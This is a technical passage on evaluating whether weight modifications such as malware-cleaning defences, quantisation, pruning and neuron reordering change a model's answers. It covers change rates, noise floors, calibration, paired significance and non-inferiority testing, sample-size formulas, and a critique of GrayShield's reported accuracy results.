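Two checkpoints with the same accuracy can give different answers. Suppose a classifier labels 40,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images correctly. After a defence changes its weights, it gets 500 of those wrong and 500 of the other 10,000 right. Its accuracy is still 80%, even though the result changed for 1,000 images.

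The 500 losses are broken answers and the 500 gains are repaired answers. A wrong answer can also turn into a different wrong answer, which never affects accuracy. If B, R and W are the numbers of broken, repaired and wrong-to-wrong changes among N test items, then

accuracy change = (R − B) / N

change rate = (B + R + W) / N

prediction agreement = 1 − change rate

If 300 more images move from one wrong class to another, the accuracy change is still 0, the change rate is 2.6% and the agreement is 97.4%. The tester can calculate all three from the saved predictions. On SQuAD, the comparison should use the normalised answers, so that a lost comma doesn't count as a change. A significance test on B and R can show whether the net change is larger than chance would explain, but it doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour changed.

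Agreement between the original and cleaned models' answers matters because the user of a cleaning program expects the same model without the payload. Wrong answers that become correct after cleaning are welcome, but they still show that cleaning altered the model.

### Evidence from compressed models

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) drew attention to this problem in compressed language models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They quantised models in six ways and ran them on seven tests. Accuracy mostly stayed within 2 pp of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. They call these switches "flips" and don't count changes from one wrong answer to another. Including those changes would have raised their multiple-choice figures by another 20% to 40%, so a paper has to state which count it uses.

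Repaired answers nearly balance broken ones because wrong answers are more likely to change than right ones. This offsets the odds on a four-option question, where any change to a right answer breaks it, but a changed wrong answer has only about one chance in three of becoming right. Wrong answers tend to have smaller margins (the gap between the probabilities of the model's best and second-best options), so a small disturbance is more likely to change them. When Dutta and colleagues quantised the chat version of Llama-2-70B to 4 bits, 13.2% of its wrong answers on MMLU changed, but only 5.0% of its right ones.

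Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, analysed 1,707 public comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one test. The median share of answers that switched between right and wrong was 12.0%, about five times the median accuracy change of 2.2 pp. In 145 comparisons the two accuracies were identical, but some answers had still switched in 128 of them. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and 34 others went from wrong to right. Many of the models are community versions from 2023, so the size of these changes is weak evidence of what a mild defence would do. The ratio may be more general, because it was also about five in a newer group of models that changed only a third as much.

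Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, published the full breakdown for two models that choose one option from a fixed list. These are the results for the larger one, with 27 billion weights, on 31,275 questions:

| Quantised version | Broken | Repaired | Wrong to wrong | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 126 | 104 | 34 | −22 |
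| 8-bit (FP8) | 241 | 208 | 71 | −33 |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 436 | 430 | 134 | −6 |
| 4-bit (NVFP4) | 762 | 560 | 180 | −202 |

The Q4_K_M version has the highest accuracy of the four, but it changed 1,000 answers, almost four times as many as Q8_0. Ranking defences by net accuracy could likewise favour one that changes many answers.

### Measures based on probabilities

The change rate covers only final answers. Before an answer changes, a modification may already have shifted the numbers behind it. Researchers measure this most often with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives outcome v the probability p(v) and the modified model gives it q(v), then

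KL divergence = Σ p(v) × log( p(v) / q(v) )

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The tester calculates it for each image or token position and averages the results.

KL divergence and the change rate can rank modifications differently. Suppose a model chooses between two answers with probabilities of 51% and 49%, and a modification swaps them. The answer changes, but the KL divergence is only 0.0008. If the probabilities instead go from 99% and 1% to 70% and 30%, the answer stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.31, almost 400 times as large.

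Top-k overlap is the share of positions at which both models have the same k highest-scoring outcomes, in any order. It becomes stricter as k grows. If two top-ten lists share only nine tokens, the position counts as a mismatch. For longer lists, testers often use Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens across both lists, or 9/11 in this example.

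The largest logit difference is the biggest change in any logit, the raw score that a model converts into a probability. It can reveal isolated extreme errors, but not whether they matter. For example, adding 5 to every logit gives a difference of 5 but leaves every probability the same. Because it is a maximum, it also tends to grow with the amount of text tested.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses |
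|---|---|---|
| Change rate and agreement | Different final answers | Changes in confidence |
| KL divergence | Shifts in the probabilities of likely outcomes | Large relative changes in outcomes the original considered very unlikely |
| Top-k overlap | New candidates among the leading k | Changes of order within the k |
| Largest logit difference | The single worst deviation | Whether it affects any answer |

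The right measure depends on how people use the model. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that quantising a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, to 4 bits changed 6.2% of its top classifications. It also reports that, in classifiers that kept their top-1 accuracy, the set of top five labels stayed the same for only 28% to 47% of inputs. That would matter for a photo app that suggests five labels, but not for one that shows only the first.

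### Why an exact reordering still changes outputs

Reordering is exact only in ideal arithmetic, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. In bfloat16, the next number above 1 is 1.0078125. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two orders:

(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 0.0043 + 1, which rounds to 1.0078125

(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 = 1 + 0.0027, which rounds to 1

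Each of the two small numbers disappears when added to 1 separately, but if they are added together first, their sum is just large enough to round the result up. With 32-bit floats both orders give the same result here, but changing the order of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 can still change the last bit of their sum. Each unit in a network adds hundreds or thousands of products, and reordering the units in the previous layer changes the order in which those products are added.

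Wood and Stringer measured the effect on 500 sentences from WikiText-2, each 20 to 100 tokens long. They gave both versions of a model the same text and compared their predictions for the 1,000 highest-scoring tokens at every position. They repeated this for five random reorderings in bfloat16. The averages below come from reordering every part of the model that their method covers.

| Model | KL divergence | Same top token | Same top ten | Largest logit difference |
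|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama (1.1B) | 0.00056 | 98.75% | 87.22% | 1.50 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00176 | 98.67% | 88.26% | 4.35 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.00293 | 97.06% | 73.59% | 4.05 |

The five reorderings gave similar results. TinyLlama's lowest top-token agreement was 98.69%, so an unlucky draw is not a serious concern for this model.

The top token differed at 1.25% of positions, but the share of SQuAD answers that would change may differ from this. In this test both models always continued from the original text, so one changed prediction could not affect the next, as it can when a model writes an answer. If the rate were the same on SQuAD and positions were independent, a five-token answer would stay identical with probability 0.9875⁵, or about 94%. The true figure is probably higher, because the next word of an answer is usually easier to predict than the next word of an encyclopaedia article.

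Wood and Stringer also compared the original models with quantised versions to put the size of the effect in context. The table gives the worst of the five draws for reordering.

| Modification | TinyLlama, KL | TinyLlama, same top token | Mistral-7B, KL | Mistral-7B, same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 0.00058 | 98.69% | 0.00194 | 98.61% |
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 0.00209 | 97.60% | 0.00103 | 98.43% |
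| 8-bit (LLM.int8()) | 0.01635 | 93.22% | 0.00944 | 94.93% |
| 6-bit (Q6_K) | 0.02134 | 94.60% | 0.10281 | 95.11% |

On TinyLlama, reordering changed the outputs less than any quantisation method did. On Mistral-7B, the ranking depends on the measure, so reporting only one can determine which method looks better. Q8_0 had about half the KL divergence of reordering but changed the top token slightly more often. The 6-bit version had more than ten times the KL divergence of the LLM.int8() version but kept the top token slightly more often. Large errors at a few positions probably raised the 6-bit version's average, since its largest logit difference was 14.7, compared with 6.4 for LLM.int8().

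Higher precision almost removes the effect of reordering. On TinyLlama, switching from bfloat16 to 32-bit arithmetic reduced the average KL divergence from 0.0005 to 0.00000000006, a factor of about 8 million, and the largest logit difference by a factor of about 4,100. These reductions are consistent, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the logit error when errors are small. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic reduced the KL divergence by a further factor of a few hundred.

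Testing at higher precision is also a good way to find programming errors. If a reordering program fails to rearrange one layer, the damage remains at any precision, whereas rounding error shrinks as precision increases. A tester should therefore run every supposedly exact defence in 32-bit arithmetic, even if users will run the model in 16-bit.

### The same model can disagree with itself

Rounding also changes outputs when the weights stay the same. A server usually processes several requests together in a batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a program on a graphics card can give the same result every time for one batch size but a different result for another, because the software splits up the sums differently. The answer to a question can therefore depend on which other questions arrive with it. The noise floor is the rate of changed answers caused by such differences alone.

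Yuan and colleagues ran each model on 12 setups that combined two types of graphics card, two numbers of cards and three batch sizes. They used greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 500 maths problems had a standard deviation across the setups of 0.94 pp in bfloat16, 0.34 pp in float16 and 0.13 pp in 32-bit arithmetic. If a tester measures the baseline on one card and the defence on another in bfloat16, a loss of 0.5 pp on such a test is very weak evidence that the defence reduces accuracy.

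In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) ran an unmodified language model with 4 billion weights on 3,380 questions, then restarted the program and ran it again. The restart changed 24.56% of the generated texts and switched 1.38% of the answers between right and wrong. When Rane also shuffled the questions, the figures rose to 29.00% and 1.72%. Long maths solutions accounted for most of the switches, so the noise floor is probably lower on SQuAD, where answers are short.

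Rounding the model's weights to 8 bits switched 3.38% of the answers, about twice the noise floor, while accuracy stayed within 1 pp. Rane then repeated the tests with batch-invariant kernels, programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch contains. Restarting and shuffling no longer changed any tokens, but 8-bit weights still switched 3.43% of the answers.

Subtracting the noise floor from a defence's change rate can understate the defence's effect. In this comparison, subtraction gives an effect of about 1.7 pp in the ordinary setup, but the effect was 3.43% with the noise removed. The two figures differ because noise and quantisation often affect the same uncertain answers. A paper should report both the noise floor and the defence's change rate, and give the difference only as a supplement.

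The noise floor also varies between software and between versions of a model. Blagojevich and Sunderland ran the 27B model and a 9B one on 2,400 questions with each of these changes:

| Change | Answers changed (range over both models) |
|---|---|
| Restart in the engine llama.cpp, unquantised model | 0 |
| Restart in the engine vLLM, unquantised model | 0–4 |
| Restart in vLLM, 4-bit NVFP4 model | 20–22 |
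| Batch size of 8 instead of 1 | 8–15 |
| Different engine | 6–16 |
| 8-bit quantisation (Q8_0) in llama.cpp | 21–25 |
| 4-bit quantisation (NVFP4) in vLLM | 136–139 |

llama.cpp gave identical output on repeat runs here, so all 21 to 25 changed answers after Q8_0 quantisation come from the new weights. Noise could change almost as many answers in a test that compared two engines or restarted a less stable version. Restarts changed the answers of the quantised NVFP4 models much more than those of the originals, so the modified checkpoint needs its own repeat runs.

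One repeat isn't enough to measure numerical noise. Across three starts of the 27B NVFP4 model, the pairs differed on 4, 22 and 22 answers. In Rane's experiment, pairs of restarts differed on 25 to 62 questions, and an automatic check based on the pair with the fewest differences wrongly rejected an unchanged model. Rane recommends at least three runs.

Smaller models in 32-bit arithmetic can be much more stable. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, ran an encoder with 421 million weights at batch sizes of 1, 4, 16 and 64, and none of its 2,294 answers changed. Switching to bfloat16 changed 21 of them. They used one graphics card and one software version, so other hardware could add noise.

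### Testing a defence against the noise floor

A practical procedure follows from these results:

1. Run the unmodified model at least three times. Restart the program each time and vary the order of the questions or the batch size.
2. If users will have different hardware, add a run on a second type of graphics card.
3. Save every answer and, where possible, the probabilities behind it.
4. Compare every pair of these runs. The average change rate is the noise floor, and the highest shows how unstable it is.
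5. Run the modified model under the same conditions, also at least three times, and compare each run with the unmodified ones.
6. Report the change rate next to the noise floor, with separate counts of broken, repaired and wrong-to-wrong answers. Do the same for KL divergence.
7. Repeat the comparison in 32-bit arithmetic or with batch-invariant kernels, to see what remains when there is little or no noise.

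Batch-invariant kernels bring the noise floor on one machine close to zero, so any remaining difference comes from the defence. A reordering defence is still not exact with these kernels, because the modified file lists the numbers in a new order. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), results from such kernels can still differ between types of graphics card.

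Wood and Stringer compared reordering with quantisation but did not report a rerun of the unmodified model. If changing only the batch size changes TinyLlama's top token at about 1.2% of positions, reordering adds nothing that users don't already experience; if it changes none, the defence causes the whole difference. Rounding could also produce differences about as large as those in Gilkarov and Dubin's reordering results, where VGG-11 classified one fewer image correctly and Llama's F1 varied by 0.2 pp.

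### Were the changed answers near ties?

Someone defending a weight modification could argue that most changed answers were close decisions anyway, and the evidence largely supports this. On the 9B model, Blagojevich and Sunderland found that the original's top probability was below 70% for only 16.3% of the questions, but these included every question whose answer Q8_0 changed and 86% of those whose answer NVFP4 changed. In Rane's test, the 10% of questions with the smallest margins accounted for 70% of the switches caused by settings that should have no effect in exact arithmetic.

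Near ties also explain why accuracy barely changes. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 50.5% and 49.5%, and these match how often each answer is right, switching from the first to the second in a thousand such cases would lose only about ten right answers on average.

But a test set may contain fewer near ties than the inputs a model meets in real use. Khan and Tiwari tested their encoder on questions like those in its training data and on unfamiliar ones from public tests. Near ties made up 4% of the familiar questions and 59% of the unfamiliar ones. Rounding the weights to 4 bits changed the answers to 4.3% of the familiar questions and 21.4% of the unfamiliar ones. A defence that looks harmless on ImageNet could therefore change many more answers on blurred or unusual photographs.

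Stronger modifications also change confident answers. The 27B NVFP4 model changed 28 of the 19,233 answers in which the original had at least 90% confidence, while neither 8-bit version changed any. Changes to near-tied answers don't always cancel out. The 9B NVFP4 model got 769 answers wrong that the original got right, and only 472 right that the original got wrong.

A tester can check the reply by comparing the original margins of the answers the defence changed with those of the answers that changed in the noise runs. If the margins are small in both groups and the change rates are similar, the defence does no more harm than an ordinary restart. If the defence also changes answers with large margins, its effect differs from that of noise.

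### Classes and inputs that lose more than the average

An average accuracy loss of 0.2 pp could be spread across all ImageNet classes or concentrated in a few. Hooker, Courville and colleagues investigated this with ResNet-50 in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019). They trained 30 models for each level of pruning and counted the classes whose accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average. They also counted the images for which the compressed models' most common answer differed from the original models' most common answer.

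| Modification | Loss of top-1 accuracy | Classes affected unevenly | Images with a new usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of weights pruned | 0.22 pp | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 0.81 pp | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 1.66 pp | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 4.08 pp | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit floats | 0.03 pp | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit integers | 0.22 pp | 119 | 2,093 |

The test for uneven harm used a 5% significance level, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would be flagged by chance. The counts for 16-bit floats and 30% pruning are close to this number, while those for heavy pruning are far above it. The 8-bit models lost as much accuracy as the 30% pruned ones but had almost twice as many flagged classes. The counts of changed answers also need a noise floor. Converting weights to 16-bit floats should hardly matter, yet it changed the answers on more images than 30% pruning did, so most of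 the changes at mild settings probably reflect variation between the groups of models.

Many of the affected images are hard for people too. In a study with 85 participants, 20% of the affected images sampled had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images. Several objects appeared in 59% of the affected images sampled and 40% of the others. Part of the apparent harm may therefore come from disagreement about labels.

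Later research confirmed the uneven pattern and looked for causes. Work by Paganini from 2020, cited in *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), found it across many models and classes. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) traces it partly to differences in gradient norms, which measure how strongly a group's errors would still change the weights after training. Retraining removed much of the imbalance. In small models that detect network intrusions, *Input-Layer Starvation* attributes most of the uneven damage to pruning every layer by the same recipe, so a better recipe can avoid that damage.

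Recent image models show the same problem. Zhang (2026, *Sparse but Not Simpler*) removed 70% of a vision transformer's weights without retraining it. Accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48%, or from 46 to 24 of the 50 images in that class. In *An accuracy-aware extension to LRP-based pruning for CNNs* (2025), accuracy on single classes also collapsed as VGG-16 was pruned. That paper tracks worst-class accuracy, which is a useful addition to the average.

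Small class differences are hard to interpret, though, because each image counts for 2 pp of its class's accuracy. If the 500 broken and 500 repaired answers in the opening example fell on classes at random, about nine of the 1,000 classes would lose at least three images, or 6 pp. Zhang found that fine-tuning without pruning shifted class accuracies by a standard deviation of 5.3 pp, almost as much as the further 5.7 pp from 70% pruning. When Zhang split each class's images in half, the classes that lost most in one half only moderately matched those that lost most in the other.

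A tester can guard against false alarms by finding the classes that lose the most accuracy on one half of the images, then measuring how much accuracy those classes lose on the other half. If the defence is random, the same classes should also lose accuracy in more than one draw. When each class has few images, combining the results for related classes, such as all reptiles, helps.

A weight change can also reduce accuracy more on unusual inputs than on others in the same class. In *Recti-Q* (2026), a small vision transformer with 4-bit weights lost 5.62 pp on images with severely altered contrast, which the ordinary ImageNet score did not reveal. Blagojevich and Sunderland's 9B model in FP8, tested on customer requests, became 0.66 pp worse at recognising requests outside its list of topics, while its accuracy on listed topics held steady. On SQuAD 2.0, the HasAns and NoAns scores can reveal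 a similar imbalance, and splitting results by question type and answer length may reveal more.

### Changes in confidence

A modification can leave an answer alone but make the model more or less sure of it. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on about 80% of the answers to which it gives an 80% probability. The usual measure sorts answers into groups with similar confidence and computes

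expected calibration error = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

where n_g is the number of answers in group g. If a model is 90% confident on average in a group of answers but right on only 80% of them, the group contributes 10 pp, weighted by its share of all answers.

A model's calibration can get much worse even when few of its answers change. When Khan and Tiwari deleted the top six of their encoder's 28 layers, only 0.9% of its answers on familiar question types changed, but its calibration error rose from 5.9% to 39.2%. They repaired this by dividing every logit by a single number T, the temperature, before computing the probabilities. This changes the model's confidence but not the order of the options, so no answer changes. They chose T to match the original model's probabilities, which required no labels, and the error fell to 3.6%.

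Milder changes to the weights often have little effect on calibration. In Blagojevich and Sunderland's tests, the 9B model's calibration error was 3.55% originally, 3.66% in NVFP4 and 3.43% in Q4_K_M, although both 4-bit versions lost accuracy. A good calibration score therefore doesn't prove that the answers are intact. Fine-tuning can affect calibration more. In Zhang's unpruned vision transformer, it raised average confidence from 78% to 89% while top-1 accuracy fell from 83.7% to 81.6%.

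Some cleaning methods could make a model less confident in a predictable way. Writing zeros into the lowest 19 fraction bits shrinks the weights by about 2%, and in VGG-16 without batch normalisation this shrinkage builds up from layer to layer. If we ignore the biases and assume every weight shrinks equally, 16 layers multiply every logit by 0.98¹⁶, or 0.72. The classes stay in the same order, but if two classes compete and their logits are 3 apart, the probability of the higher-scoring class falls from 95% to 90%. Overwriting the bits with random values should largely avoid this.

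Calibration matters whenever a program acts on a probability, such as when it sends uncertain photographs to a person or declines to answer a SQuAD 2.0 question. A tester should report the calibration error before and after the modification, using the same groups, and how many answers cross the program's threshold. If temperature scaling repairs the calibration, the published defence should include the temperature, because a user who downloads only the cleaned weights will get uncorrected probabilities.

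## Deciding whether a measured drop is real and small enough

If a ResNet-50 classifies 50 fewer of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images correctly after cleaning, its accuracy on those images has fallen by 0.10 pp. But users will run the cleaned model on other images, and a different set of 50,000 might have shown a loss of 0.15 pp or a small gain. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test items as a random sample from a much larger population of possible items. On that assumption, a tester can estimate how far the measured loss may be from the loss in the whole population.

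### Scoring both checkpoints on the same items

Both checkpoints should be tested on the same items, so that item difficulty largely cancels out when their scores are compared. If each were tested on a different set, one might score higher only because its items were easier.

Let b be the number of broken answers and c the number of repaired ones among n items. Give each item a value d, which is 1 if its answer broke, −1 if it was repaired and 0 otherwise. The measured loss is the mean of d:

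loss = (b − c) / n

Because d² is 1 for every broken or repaired answer, the mean of d² is (b + c)/n. The variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean:

variance = (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured loss and the loss in the population. It equals √(variance / n), which simplifies to

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured loss. Suppose a defence breaks 260 of 50,000 answers and repairs 210:

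loss = 50 / 50,000 = 0.10 pp

SE = √(470 − 0.05) / 50,000 = 0.043 pp

95% interval = 0.10 ± 0.085 = 0.015 to 0.185 pp

Many evaluation programs print a separate standard error for each model's accuracy p, computed as √(p(1 − p)/n). At 76% accuracy this is 0.19 pp. Combining two such errors as if the runs were independent gives an interval of about ±0.53 pp, which is six times too wide and makes the loss of 0.10 pp look like chance. A tester who used different images for each model would need about 39 times as many images to match the precision of the paired comparison.

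Pairing narrows the interval more when the models are more alike. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of language models and found that pairing typically narrows the interval by a factor of about 1.4. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) estimates a factor of 2.2 for a compressed model that switches 10% of its answers between right and wrong. In the ImageNet example, only 0.94% of answers switch, so the factor is 6.2.

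The calculation needs b and c, which readers cannot work out from two published accuracies. On a 512-item test where answers changed at the same rates, the paired interval would be about ±0.84 pp. Only about five answers would have changed, too few for the normal approximation behind the factor 1.96 to be reliable.

### McNemar's test

The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test for this situation in 1947. It starts from the hypothesis that the modification is equally likely to break an answer as to repair one, and computes

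(b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The example gives 50²/470, or 5.3, which is good evidence of a real loss.

An exact version of the test works even when few answers change. If breaking and repairing an answer are equally likely, b behaves like the number of heads in b + c fair coin tosses. The probability of 260 or more heads in 470 tosses is 1.2%. A two-sided test, which also counts equally large gains, gives 2.4%.

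Kübler and colleagues recommend the one-sided exact test for compressed models. They tested variants of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 25,282 items from six tests:

| Variant | Broken | Repaired | Loss | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, run again | 163 | 168 | −0.02 pp | 0.63 |
| 8-bit version (FP8) | 1,095 | 1,106 | −0.04 pp | 0.60 |
| Original with an 8-bit cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.79 pp | 0.00002 |
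| 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 1.73 pp | below 10⁻¹⁴ |

The cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens. The 8-bit version and the 8-bit cache changed almost the same number of answers, but only the cache broke clearly more answers than it repaired. A high change rate is therefore not evidence of an accuracy loss.

### No significant difference does not mean no loss

Suppose a test with 512 items finds five broken answers and four repaired ones. The measured loss is 0.2 pp, with a 95% interval from a gain of 0.95 pp to a loss of 1.34 pp. The loss is far from significant, but that isn't enough to report that the defence preserves accuracy, because the interval includes losses of more than 1 pp. The smaller the test, the less likely a real loss is to be significant, while in a very large test even a trivial loss becomes significant.

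In a non-inferiority test, the tester first sets a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss in accuracy they will accept. The test starts from the assumption that the true loss is at least that large, and the defence passes only if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below the margin. The test sets no limit on gains. An equivalence test does, which suits users who want the model's accuracy to stay the same.

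With a margin of 0.5 pp, significance and non-inferiority can combine in four ways:

| Items | Broken | Repaired | 95% interval for the loss | Significant loss? | Passes at 0.5 pp? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 260 | 210 | 0.015 to 0.185 pp | Yes | Yes |
| 50,000 | 240 | 230 | −0.065 to 0.105 pp | No | Yes |
| 50,000 | 600 | 250 | 0.59 to 0.81 pp | Yes | No |
| 512 | 5 | 4 | −0.95 to 1.34 pp | No | No |

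The first row is the earlier example. Its loss is statistically significant but small enough to pass. It would fail with a margin of 0.1 pp.

Singh tested 309 comparisons between newer compressed models and their originals, both for a significant difference and for equivalence within 2 percentage points in either direction. Equivalence was established in 53 comparisons and a significant difference in 19, with three counted in both groups. The other 240 (78%) showed neither, so those tests were too small to establish either result.

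Papers differ on which confidence interval has to lie below the margin. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, prove that the standard equivalence test at the 5% level amounts to checking a 90% interval. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends the stricter 95% interval, with which a defence whose true loss equals the margin passes about 2.5% of the time. Either interval is acceptable if the tester chooses it in advance.

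Readers may have their own margins, so it also helps to publish the smallest margin at which the defence would pass. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports its results this way. At the 5% level, this margin for the ImageNet example is 0.10 + 1.645 × 0.043, or 0.17 pp.

### Choosing the margin

The margin depends on how much loss users would accept, so it can't be calculated from a formula. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* advises basing it on a concrete requirement or a known noise floor instead of a round number. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) justifies its margin as smaller than any difference likely to matter, about a tenth of the effect under study, and about as large as the variation between training runs.

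The accuracy a cleaning program loses can be compared with the loss from ordinary compression. PyTorch's 8-bit ResNet-50 scores 0.21 pp below the 32-bit version, and some users accept that loss in return for a smaller file. A margin of 0.2 pp would allow the cleaning program about the same loss. An even smaller margin could be justified, because most users gain nothing from cleaning.

The margin should also suit the baseline. A drop of 0.5 pp is 0.6% of the correct answers for a ResNet-50 with 80.86% accuracy, but 2.8% of the score for the Llama-3.2-1B baseline of 18.09% F1 that Gilkarov and Dubin reported. The margin should also account for repeated cleaning. If a hub cleans a file and the user cleans it again, each step could pass at 0.5 pp while the two together lose almost 1 pp.

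Some margins depend more on what the test can detect than on what users need. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) set its margin at 2 pp before the results were in and notes that its comparisons could not have supported a smaller one. It advises a smaller margin where mistakes have serious consequences, which would require a larger test.

A test result is much weaker evidence if the margin was chosen after the results were known. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) reports that its 3 pp margin was chosen after the data were seen. For two model sizes, the p-value was 0.051, just above the 0.05 limit. A slightly larger margin would have turned both failures into passes, so readers need to know when the margin was chosen.

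Many claims of preserved accuracy have no margin. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, taken from papers, model cards and software documentation. None came with a margin stated in advance or a public release of the individual answers from the tests it relied on.

### How many items a test needs

Let q be the share of answers that break or are repaired, L the true loss and m the margin. For an 80% chance of passing a non-inferiority test, the number of items has to be about

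n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × q / (m − L)²

The 1.645 corresponds to a 90% interval and the 0.842 to the 80% chance. Using a 95% interval instead raises n by 27%. With the ImageNet example's change rate of 0.94%, the formula gives:

| Margin | Items needed if the true loss is 0 | Items needed if the true loss is 0.1 pp |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pp | 580 | 720 |
| 0.5 pp | 2,300 | 3,600 |
| 0.2 pp | 14,500 | 58,000 |
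| 0.1 pp | 58,000 | No number is enough |

If the defence causes no true loss of accuracy, halving the margin quadruples the number of test items needed. The full ImageNet validation set is therefore slightly too small to give such a defence an 80% chance of passing at a margin of 0.1 pp, unless the defence changes fewer answers than in this example.

The number of items required depends on how many answers change, so a harder test does not necessarily need more. In the comparisons that Singh collected, compression typically changed 14.0% of answers on MMLU and 4.8% on GPQA, a harder science test. A margin of 2 pp required 2,164 MMLU questions but only 749 from GPQA. These counts are correct only for a non-inferiority test, although Singh presents them as sufficient for an equivalence test. For equivalence, the interval must stay within limits on both sides, so the same counts give a 60%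 chance of passing, and an 80% chance requires 39% more items.

If a defence causes no true loss but switches 2% of the exact-match results on SQuAD 1.1's 10,570 development questions between right and wrong, the smallest margin it has an 80% chance of meeting is 0.34 pp. If it switches 12%, that margin is 0.84 pp. Both margins are too small because they treat SQuAD questions as independent of each other, which they are not.

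### GrayShield's accuracy results

These issues affect a published claim about GrayShield, the overwriting method of Foundjem and colleagues. GrayShield writes a Gray code, a sequence in which each number differs from the previous one by a single bit (000, 001, 011, 010 and so on).

The team tested four transformer models. BERT-base and RoBERTa-base classified film-review sentences as positive or negative (SST-2), and ViT-Base/16 and a Swin model classified CIFAR-10 images. The main text calls the Swin model Swin-Base, but the supplement lists Swin-Tiny, so a reader cannot be sure which checkpoint to use. The team infected each model with each of two malware files and compared seven defences on the eight resulting pairs. Every evaluation used 512 items, and every experiment used the same run seed.

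| Defence | Mean accuracy loss |
|---|---|
| GrayShield | −0.10 pp |
| Random noise | −0.02 pp |
| Random bit flips | 0.01 pp |
| Selective weight perturbation | 0.05 pp |
| 8-bit quantisation | 0.07 pp |
| Overwriting with one fixed pattern | 0.09 pp |
| Fine-tuning | 0.38 pp |

A negative loss is a gain, so GrayShield has the best average in the table. With 512 items, one answer changes accuracy by 1/512, or about 0.195 pp. The paper calls this resolution "sufficient to reliably detect sub-1% performance changes", but it doesn't determine whether a difference between two scores could be due to chance.

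If the defence breaks five answers and repairs none, McNemar's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0625. If it breaks six, the p-value is 0.031. The smallest loss that can be significant at the 0.05 level is therefore six answers out of 512, or 1.17 pp. The more sensitive one-sided test still needs five broken answers, or 0.98 pp, and any repaired answers raise both minimums. One evaluation on 512 items cannot reliably detect a loss below 1 pp.

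The average gain of 0.10 pp is also only four net answers in 4,096, if it is a plain average over the eight model-payload pairs. Even that count may overstate the evidence, because GrayShield replaces all the bits that held the hidden data. If it used the same secret key each time, cleaning a model should produce the same file whichever malware it contained. The eight pairs would then include only four different cleaned checkpoints, and the gain would be two net answers in 2,048, counted twice.

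A signed average can also hide a loss on one model, because a gain on another cancels it. If a defence lost four correct answers on BERT and gained four on ViT, its average loss would be zero, although BERT's accuracy had fallen by 0.78 pp. A user downloads one model, so a paper should report the loss for each model.

The ranking of the defences is also uncertain. Apart from fine-tuning, all the averages lie within 0.19 pp of each other, which is about one answer per evaluation. The paper reports that GrayShield's absolute accuracy change differs significantly from that of fixed-pattern overwriting, with a p-value of 0.009. However, the reported effect size of 0.42 standard deviations, with eight cases per defence, implies a p-value of about 0.4. The corresponding result for 8-bit quantisation has the same inconsistency.

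The results are still evidence against a large loss. If GrayShield changed answers at the low rate in the ImageNet example, the interval for the average over four models would be roughly ±0.4 pp, though each model's interval would be about ±0.84 pp. Testing the two image models on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would narrow each one's interval to about ±0.19 pp.

### SQuAD questions that share a passage

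The formulas so far assume that items are independent, but SQuAD 1.1's development questions share passages, with about five questions for each of the 2,067 passages. If a weight modification makes a model misread a passage, several answers that were correct may become wrong. Five such errors are weaker evidence of a real drop than five errors from different passages.

Miller names SQuAD among the tests that need clustered standard errors, which allow for such groups. For a paired difference, the tester adds up the deviations within each passage before squaring them:

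SE = √( Σ over passages of (Σ over questions of (d − mean d))² ) / n

If every changed answer is in a different passage, the standard error is almost the same as before. If answers always change in groups of five within a passage, all becoming wrong or all becoming right, each group contributes 25 to the sum instead of 5, and the standard error grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

Miller found that clustering made the standard error of a single model's score 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, which has about three. The effect on a before-and-after comparison of SQuAD scores may be smaller, because a passage that is difficult for both checkpoints lowers both scores.

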